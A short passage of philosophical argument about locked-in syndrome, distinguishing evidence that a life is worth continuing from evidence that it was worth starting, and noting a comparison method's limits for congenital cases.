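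Most people with locked-in syndrome had decades of ordinary life before the stroke or injury that caused it. Their present happiness is evidence about whether their lives are worth continuing, but almost no evidence about whether those lives were worth starting, which for most of them was never in doubt. A child locked in from birth would be a different case, but the method could not assess it because the child would have no earlier best and worst periods to compare with the present.
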